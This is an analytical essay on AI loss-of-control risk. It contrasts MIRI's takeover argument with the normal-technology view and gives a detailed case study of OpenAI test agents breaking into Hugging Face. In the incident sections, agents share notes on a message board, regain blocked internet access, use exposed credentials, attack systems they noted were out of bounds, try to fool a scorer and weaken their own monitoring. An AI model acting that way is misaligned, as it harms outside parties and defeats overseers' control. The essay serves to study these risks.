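Pinker's best-known reply is that people who fear losing control of AI confuse intelligence with a will to power, two traits that merely happened to come together in humans. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces an older piece in which he makes this argument, and he was still raising the question in November 2026 on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). His reply rebuts the film scenario in which robots resent people, but not MIRI's argument, which requires only a planner that treats interference as an obstacle.

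A better reply is that skill at planning doesn't automatically produce plans about the people in charge. Stockfish will sacrifice a queen to win, but it does nothing to stop its owner from closing the laptop, because it plans only chess moves. MIRI would answer that a general-purpose agent's plans can cover the whole world, including those people. That is partly true already, since some agents can reach the software that monitors them. So the premise depends on how far an agent's goals extend beyond its current task, which the chess example can't settle.

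Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training a system to maximise a single objective over a long period is a notorious source of misalignment, but they expect agents trained this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. That is harder to believe now that agents can finish a week's work on their own.

### Wrong goals by default

Engineers design the learning process that produces a modern AI, but they don't write its goals line by line, and they largely don't understand how the resulting network works. MIRI divides this problem into "outer alignment", which is choosing the right goal to train for, and "inner alignment", which is getting that goal, or any particular goal, into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental because developers can see and reward only behaviour.

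Its main analogy is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up with traits such as a taste for sugar and fat, which served that purpose until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to leave AI with similar stand-ins for the intended goal, which will fail once the AI is capable enough to find ways to satisfy them without serving that goal.

This premise attracts the most disagreement from people who know the argument well. The blog Bayesian Investor accepts that there is no ceiling and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, but says it disagrees with MIRI most about how hard adequate alignment is. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with thoroughly alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". If he is right, developers don't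 need to give AI human values as long as it behaves safely in the situations it will meet. MIRI would answer that one of those situations is the AI's first real chance to seize power, which nobody can test in advance.

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. The reviewers note that critics accuse their own work of endangering the world. *The Problem* also relies on analogies, and its analogy with evolution is imperfect because evolution, unlike AI developers, could not inspect its results or start again with better data. MIRI itself says that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

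A deeper difficulty is MIRI's claim that no amount of testing in safe settings can show that a superintelligence is friendly, because a hostile one would also behave well until it had an opportunity. If so, hardly any observation could count against the premise before it was too late. The premise may still be true, but confidence above 90% is hard to justify when so little evidence could lower it.

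### Lethal consequences

MIRI argues that a superintelligence with goals unrelated to people would want matter and energy that people need, and might remove people as potential rivals. The system might also kill them as a side effect, for instance by building machinery that overheats the planet. MIRI expects it to hide its abilities until it could win, and to prepare several attacks at once, only one of which would need to succeed.

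Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a system would have to get through layers of protection, from financial controls to hardened infrastructure. This is a good argument about a system somewhat more capable than people, but when applied to the AI that MIRI describes, it amounts to denying the first premise again.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker calls most of these scenarios "preposterous". His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In an earlier remark quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained more generally that people who fear AI build long chains of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

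The math partly supports the complaint. The chance that all four premises hold is the product of their separate chances, each calculated assuming the earlier premises are true. For the whole chain to reach 90%, the premises must average about 97% each. If each had a 70% chance, the result would be 24%, which is within the range of one in five to one in three that Pinker attributes to Alexander. MIRI can fairly argue that there are many routes to catastrophe, but that makes only the last premise more likely, not the premise that an AI has the wrong goals.

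In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) reports that Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points". That criticism would apply equally to a confident estimate of nearly zero. Robbins also notes that Alexander and Pinker both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it.

### Why there might be no second attempt

In Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples, institutions corrected failures after they occurred. Curbs on automated trading followed the 2010 "flash crash". American steamboat, meatpacking and garment companies competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs.

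MIRI argues that developers would have to align a superintelligence "on the first critical try". Developers currently make models behave by repeatedly letting them fail and correcting them. But how an AI behaves when it has no real chance of taking over may reveal little about how it would behave when it has one. MIRI compares this to judging whether a candidate would abuse high office by watching him play a board game. Developers might therefore draw the wrong lesson from earlier failures, and no one would be left to apply the right one after a superintelligence took over.

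*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI operating beyond human control, reaches a similar conclusion about governance. It argues that risk-based regulation assumes people can foresee the harm. Other rules improve with experience of AI in use, but that experience would come too late if the first serious failure is irreversible.

Loss of control would defeat ordinary governance only if it were total and came without a useful warning, and neither is certain. Two thirds of the concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found are bounded, so survivors would have strong reason to act. AI may also remain close to human ability for a period before going far beyond it. One commenter on MIRI's essay imagines three years of this and guesses that it would make a takeover about a third as likely. MIRI considers waiting too dangerous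 because nobody can predict where the point of no return lies.

MIRI's own remedy, a worldwide halt, would also have to work more or less the first time, and governments have never run one. MIRI suggests that governments could use its proposed off switch for lesser mishaps, such as AI systems stuck in a loop that slows down the internet, and this would partly address the problem by giving them some practice.

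### Is the risk "speculative"?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the uncertainty about it comes from gaps in our knowledge that further evidence could fill. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected the limits of their measurements. Further measurements settled the matter. When an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, by contrast, the uncertainty is mostly about how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

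Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is, as with the asteroid YR4. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category because the argument for it rests on assumptions about AI that may turn out to be false.

The comparison with YR4 is imperfect because the asteroid's path did not depend on anyone's decisions. Superintelligent AI does not exist yet, and whether it would be dangerous depends partly on what developers choose to build and how they train it. Some of the uncertainty is therefore like the uncertainty about nuclear risk, which also depends on what people decide to do.

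Even if the label fits, a 2% chance of disaster deserves the same weight whichever kind of uncertainty lies behind it, and astronomers did not ignore YR4. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that philosophers who dismiss AI risk must either be confident that it is negligible or think people should ignore a risk that isn't. Neither position looks reasonable. The argument, which also circulates as *The basic argument for AI safety*, requires only a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter objects that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any given decade. That would be a sensible starting estimate for someone who knew nothing about the present decade, but it should be revised in light of what AI did in 2026.

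The label can justify doing research before taking expensive precautions, as long as the answer is likely to come in time. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units and has a 2% chance of happening. A precaution that fully prevents it costs 15, and a study that would settle the question costs 1. Taking the precaution now is worthwhile, since it prevents an expected loss of 20. Doing the study first is better, unless there is more than about a 70% chance that the answer will come too late. If the chance of disaster is 10% instead, studying first is better only if the chance of a late answer is below about 13%. The astronomers had seven years before the possible impact. Nobody knows how long AI researchers have, and MIRI thinks the decisive test can't be run safely.

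### What agents have done so far

Some evidence on MIRI's middle premises comes from agents already in use. In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments, some gave themselves extra access, some made up results, and some tried to hide what they had done.

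These incidents support the premise about goal-directed behaviour, since agents that meet a barrier often look for a way round it. They give less support to the premise about wrong goals. A list of incidents doesn't include the total number of agent runs, so it can't show how often agents misbehave. It also doesn't explain why they do, which is why METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data.

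*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic nonetheless judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

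This again supports the premise about goal-directed behaviour. The models were pursuing a task that people had set, with too little regard for anything else, and a human mistake gave the models the chance to act as they did. MIRI could reply that recklessness in pursuit of an assigned goal is a sign that developers failed to instil the goal they wanted. Both descriptions are accurate, so such cases rarely change anyone's mind.

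OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Like those on METR's list, these cases are reported incidents rather than experimental results. The best known is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another is a breach of an Australian Medicare portal. Korman's *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) treats the Medicare breach as evidence that the real danger is mundane, and argues that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse.

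Two later cases are closer to what MIRI predicts. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. If an agent treats monitoring as an obstacle to finishing a job, the second premise holds on a small scale, though two cases are very few.

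Gray Swan, a security startup, measured rates. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) shows how often agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating is a mild form of pursuing the wrong goal, so the figures lend some support to MIRI's third premise. But the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the rates for two models from the same company differ nearly eightfold. Developers seem able to reduce cheating a great deal, whatever causes it. MIRI would say that training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying goals alone, and whether the goals have changed can't be determined from cheating rates.

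A more controlled experiment supports the normal-technology view. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes the 1,800 runs behind *The Missing Boundary*, which varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the constraints and the opportunity to do harm. Agents caused unauthorised effects only when constraints were weakened and they had an opportunity to do harm, and the effects disappeared once the constraints were restored. At current levels of ability, then, constraints can block the step from capability to power, as long as someone maintains them.

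### From these cases to a strict loss of control

None of these cases was a strict loss of control, and none seems to have come near the damage that Stix and colleagues require for a bounded one. Much would have to change before either kind occurred, and greater capability alone would not be enough.

An agent would first have to keep running where its developer couldn't reach it. Bollinger and colleagues note that the most capable agents depend on a few cloud providers for every step of reasoning, and any of these providers could notice an intruder and cut it off. But they think the gap between current systems' abilities and those needed to escape is narrowing rapidly. Anthropic's safety scale has a level for AI that is clearly capable of "replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down" indefinitely. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that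 MIRI quotes that he thought this level could arrive at any time from 2025 to 2028.

The agent would also need an aim that outlasts its task. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests were trying to finish an assignment, and nothing in that assessment suggests they had plans beyond it. To take over, an agent would have to keep a goal for months, probably across many copies, and hide it from several organisations at once. Some agents have covered their tracks, but only briefly and not very well. This evidence is biased, however, because it includes only the incidents that someone detected.

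Finally, the agent would have to defeat everyone who tried to stop it and do irreparable harm. No incident has tested whether an agent could do this. A bounded loss of control requires much less and may not involve an escape. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned a routine bug fix chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues consider this kind of failure the nearer danger because today's AI is already capable of it. They also found that supervisors check agents' work less carefully as the agents prove useful.

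## One incident, two explanations: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. People who think most harm comes from human decisions can point to staff who noticed strange activity weeks earlier and let the work continue. People who fear a loss of control can point to hundreds of agents that attacked an outside company even though they had written in their reasoning that this was out of bounds. In this case, the evidence for one explanation mostly doesn't count against the other.

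### From a missing file to an intrusion

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began during training on 8 May, when the company unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task. The task depended on online files, but OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access. While looking for a workaround, the agent left a file in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents were also reaching the internet through it. At about that time, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

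On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. By 4 July the agents were using the store so heavily that it failed. Staff then discovered the takeover, took the store offline and closed the routes they knew of. They also built a new copy of the store, which erased the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

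By the end of 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff began investigating and traced the intrusion to their own agents a day later. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

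The damage was modest for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions, most of which had failed, according to *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test.

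### How OpenAI set up the test

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible as set, because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of tasks are impossible in this way, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

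Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

OpenAI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It explained in its first disclosure that it wanted to measure the most its models could do (OpenAI, 2026). For the same reason, it let some agents work far longer than its customers can. Agents that could work longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

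### What the agents did and wrote

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

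The agents searched Hugging Face largely for clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Stealing answers was a secondary motive, because within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper behind ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their score.

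Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence in the transcripts that agents recognised they were doing something unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

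Ethical objections changed what agents did only in rare cases. One agent declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried to.

A model writes this reasoning before it acts, and the reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines the action. The quotations show that the agents mentioned the task's limit in their reasoning and that the limit did not stop them, but they don't show that the agents felt guilt or defiance.

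### How far the evidence can be trusted

The counts are fairly reliable. They come from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which Wijk and colleagues estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the main week.

Claims about the agents' motives are weaker. Three researchers had six days over three visits, and the transcripts were far too long to read. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers did not notice it lying but could not rule that out. The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds rests on checks of only 10 to 30 transcripts.

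OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily, set the dates they could study, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's existing safeguards or its handling of the incident, and the investigators could not run the main model. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

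In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that the company with the most at stake chose both the investigators and what they saw. This matters most for the human decisions, because nearly everything public about those made on 27 June and 7 July comes from OpenAI. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The public therefore can't read why staff continued the test, although it can read why the agents kept attacking.

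### A failure of management, of engineering or of alignment

Recorded Future, which sells security services, calls the incident a governance failure. It accepts that OpenAI may have needed to turn off the models' safeguards to measure their abilities, but says OpenAI should then have strengthened other protections, such as strict network isolation, resource limits and automatic shutdown when an agent crossed a boundary.

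Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, blames basic engineering more than alignment, and would look first at the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and controls how it uses them. He wants ordinary monitoring of network traffic, and records of an agent's actions that the agent cannot change. Accounts differ on how much the agents changed in this incident. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, but the changes were all small and appeared to be tests. OpenAI maintains that no tampering it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the investigators had different records.

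Cotra puts more weight on the agents' motivation. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they are still motivated to cheat.

Recorded Future and Cotra each blame one kind of failure but recommend remedies of the other kind too. Recorded Future blames governance because managers didn't insist on technical protections in the system around the model, and most of its recommendations are for such protections. Cotra blames a problem inside the model, but told Axios that the way out also requires "rules of the road" that apply to every developer and are enforced uniformly.

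OpenAI first understood the incident mainly as a security problem but later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The fuller account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four patterns of behaviour: gaming the score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

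OpenAI is isolating its research systems more strictly, having software monitor the agents' written reasoning, training models more heavily against this kind of behaviour, and centralising its response to incidents. Of these four measures, only the training changes the model itself. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI still regards the problem as mostly prosaic and is wrong to do so.

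### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual test can show which of these factors mattered. The test is whether changing one decision or behaviour, with everything else fixed, would have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face, and whether people could have recognised that factor's importance at the time. The second part is hard to judge because earlier oddities can seem like warnings once the outcome is known. For example, a stray note in a package store in May came from one attempt at a task, among the millions of attempts that OpenAI later reviewed.

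| What might have been different | Would this alone have prevented the intrusion? | Could people have known its importance then? |
|---|---|---|
| No tasks that agents could not complete as set | Probably | Partly |
| Normal safeguards left on | Probably, but at the cost of the test | Yes |
| No route to the internet, even an indirect one | Yes | Yes, by 6 July at the latest |
| Staff act on what they saw in late May | Possibly | Doubtful |
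| Staff stop the run on 27 June | No, unless they also investigate | Partly |
| No restart on 7 July until the environment is secure | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI detects its agents' activity before 11 July | Yes, if staff then stop them | Yes |
| OpenAI discloses sooner than 21 July | No | Not relevant to prevention |
| Agents stay within the limits of the task | Yes | The tendency, but not its scale |
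| Agents don't communicate | Probably, at this scale | Yes, by 27 June |
| Agents stop once they note they are out of bounds | Yes, if nearly all do | No |
| An agent alerts a person | Possibly | Partly |
| Agents know how the scorer works | Probably | No |

OpenAI had the data to identify the unsolved tasks before it ran the test. But an unsolved task may still be solvable, and hard tasks are where a new model's progress would show. A smaller change would have been to let agents report that a task seemed impossible and give them credit when they were right.

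The safeguards involve a similar trade-off, because filters that block cyberattacks would also have blocked the test. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its ordinary product instructions and harness could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A hundredfold cut would have reduced the 700 attacking agents to seven, which might have been too few to sustain a large operation, although one agent was enough to find the credentials.

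OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July come closest to an experiment. Staff closed the routes they had found and erased the message board, but within about two days agents had restored both their internet access and the board. Closing the known routes was not enough, as Cotra would expect. But the rebuilt board was still shared and still connected to the outside, so Haldar was also right about why the repairs failed.

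The repairs also show why stopping the run on 27 June would not have been enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs. A pause helps only if people use it to find out what went wrong. OpenAI paused tests in early July, but the attack still followed because the company restarted them.

The restart is the hardest decision to excuse. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know about the board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. But its own responders had identified the board on 27 June, so the company had information that the people in charge lacked. It was obvious at the time that agents taking administrator control of a shared system was serious, yet OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

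The late-May sighting may have mattered more than any later warning. On its own, it gave little reason to expect an attack on another company, and OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning then focused on coding work rather than research runs. But the model behind most of the attack was still in training while the first message board and its internet access were available. OpenAI later found that one of that model's training runs had rewarded agents for probing systems they were not meant to touch, and that they did so more often as the run went on. Acting in May might therefore have produced a better-behaved model, in which case part of the misalignment resulted from a human decision.

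The value of better detection would also have depended on how staff responded. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI expanded this monitoring after it knew what to look for. Staff did receive an alert on 27 June.

### Testing the agents' behaviour

Developers had known for a decade that models game their scores, but they hadn't seen more than a thousand agents do so together. OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The word "rare" is doubtful, because the same factors had combined in May, when blocked tasks led persistent agents to leave notes for one another.

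Without the message board, the attack would probably have been much smaller. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it had run for a very long time. But smaller intrusions would have continued. On 13 May, an agent had already used someone else's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file.

A single report to a human might have been enough. If the 1,200 agents on the board had acted independently, each with a 0.5% chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert would have been over 99%. But the agents were mostly copies of one model and tended to behave alike, so the chance would have been lower. Some noted that they had no way to report anything outside the board. The people who designed the test were responsible for creating a reporting channel, and those who trained the model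 were responsible for training agents to use it.

If the agents had known that the scorer checked only the flag, most would probably have submitted the flags they had generated and stopped. Hugging Face would have been spared, and OpenAI would have overestimated what its models could do. Hardly anyone could have predicted that agents would attack another company because they guessed wrong about how OpenAI graded them, so that mistake would be a poor target for prevention even though the attack depended on it.

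### Several causes, each of them necessary

The table contains several entries of "yes", and they fall on both sides of the dispute. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a way to make sense of this. Borrowing from the investigation of accidents in aviation and other fields, they treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes:

- System factors are choices in training and design that predispose an agent to fail. Here they include training that rewarded out-of-bounds shortcuts.
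- Contextual factors are the task, tools and information an agent meets. The impossible tasks, the shared store and the exposed credentials belong here.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming a humanlike mind. An agent that noted it was out of bounds and continued made an error of decision.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other factors. Each cause suggests a different fix, either to the training, the test or the environment.

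If either secure isolation or agents that stayed within bounds would alone have prevented the intrusion, then by the counterfactual test the lack of secure isolation and the agents' misconduct each account for 100% of the harm. These shares add up to 200%, so the question of which cause was responsible for most of the harm has no sensible answer.

The framework has no obvious place for the staff who let the run continue on 27 June or restarted testing on 7 July, since they were neither designing the agent nor part of its task. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite does have a level for unsafe supervision, and investigators of agent incidents should probably keep it.

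### Where this leaves the two views

The case weakens one premise of the normal-technology view, that AI does harm when it is deployed and not while it is being developed. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running thousands of agents with tools on a connected network is already a form of deployment. That is reasonable, but then deployment, and harm, can begin before anyone outside the company has adopted the model.

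The incident also weakens one argument that a takeover is remote, namely that agents have no aims beyond their current task. The agent that started the main board was running short of budget when it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more time. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others. A project can therefore outlast the agent that began it, though the aim of this one was still to pass a test, which is far from the lasting hidden goals that MIRI describes.

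Whether OpenAI lost control depends on how control is defined. For almost two weeks, its agents did things it had not authorised and did not know about, but once staff understood what was happening, they could still stop it. They blocked the test on 20 July and had shut down all known workloads of that model family by 23 July, though they found one more version to shut down on 29 July.

The case also doesn't show how well outside defences would cope with a larger attack. Hugging Face did shut the agents out without OpenAI's help, but the attack had already faded by then. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had suddenly stopped running early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The investigation left open whether the agents would have been willing to do something much worse.

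The easiest way to prevent the intrusion would have been for managers to keep the tests off until the environment was secure. They had that option because the agents left so many traces. Almost all the deception that Wijk and colleagues found was aimed at the automated scorer or security software rather than at people. Equally capable agents that hid from staff might not have set off the alert of 27 June or crashed the store on 4 July, and managers would then have had no reason to hesitate before restarting.

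## Harm that builds up from many decisions no one directs

In the Hugging Face case, investigators could point to particular decisions by staff and particular behaviour by agents. Some harms can't be traced to a few specific decisions or faults. Suppose a thousand employers each decide, for sound commercial reasons, to give AI the work they used to give trainees. No system malfunctions and nobody intends harm, but many graduates can't find a first job. This fits the normal-technology view in that people made every decision. It also resembles a loss of control, because nobody chose the combined result and no employer can reverse it alone.

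### Structural risk and the problem of many hands

Analysts used to divide the risks of AI mainly into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's plan. They added structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes people's incentives and circumstances. Structural risk can arise without misuse and, like systemic risk, without a faulty system. It is distinct because the danger would be about as great if any one person or firm had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

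One example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state find its rival's missiles, the rival might fear losing them and attack first in a crisis. AI would have made that war more likely, even if neither side used AI to fight it.

Incentives also affect how people build and use AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that better engineers might have helped, but that the pressure to take risks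 would have remained.

Still, somebody switched off the brake, and pressure from above only partly excuses that. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson rejects two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively. He would judge each official separately, by whether that person helped cause the outcome and did so willingly.

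The terms "structural" and "many hands" differ in what they imply about blame. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, says that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. With "many hands", several people may have been in the wrong, and the difficulty is working out who they were and how much each contributed.

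### Two accounts of a slow catastrophe

Two more recent ideas specifically concern catastrophes, whereas structural risk and many hands need not involve one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) starts from the usual definition of an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. It distinguishes "decisive" risks, which come from one abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" risks, which come from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse.

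Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has ruined public debate, and insecure household devices are everywhere. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into war. A society without these earlier problems might have recovered from the same attack.

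Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government because those systems no longer depend on them. This can happen without an attacker or a collapse. Everything may appear to work well throughout, and the economy may grow quickly.

| Idea | What it concerns | Needs a final shock? | Existential? |
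|---|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | Incentives that make harm likely whoever is in charge | No | Not necessarily |
| Many hands | Whom to blame when many people contributed | No | Not necessarily |
| Accumulative existential risk | Damage that leaves society too weak to survive a shock | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that stop needing people, and so stop serving them | No | In its extreme form |

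### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

The argument for gradual disempowerment has six steps in the original, which reduce to four premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. Competition rewards firms and states that hand more decisions to AI.
4. Each loss of human influence makes further losses easier.

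If all four hold and nothing interrupts the process, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens to them, even if no AI system seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues support the first premise with facts about the American economy. Payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70% of it. Firms need people both as workers and as customers, and most customers have money because they work. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on guards, who can refuse orders. This dependence has historically given rulers a reason to educate people and grant them political rights.

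There is also evidence from "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a windfall if they came first. But the Norwegian state has always needed its citizens, who still pay high taxes and do nearly all of the country's work, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without them.

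Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines. Looms and calculators took over narrow tasks, and people moved to more complex work. AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including any new jobs. A state that taxed AI companies would have less reason to maintain a skilled population, and one with automated surveillance and weapons would need fewer loyal police officers and soldiers.

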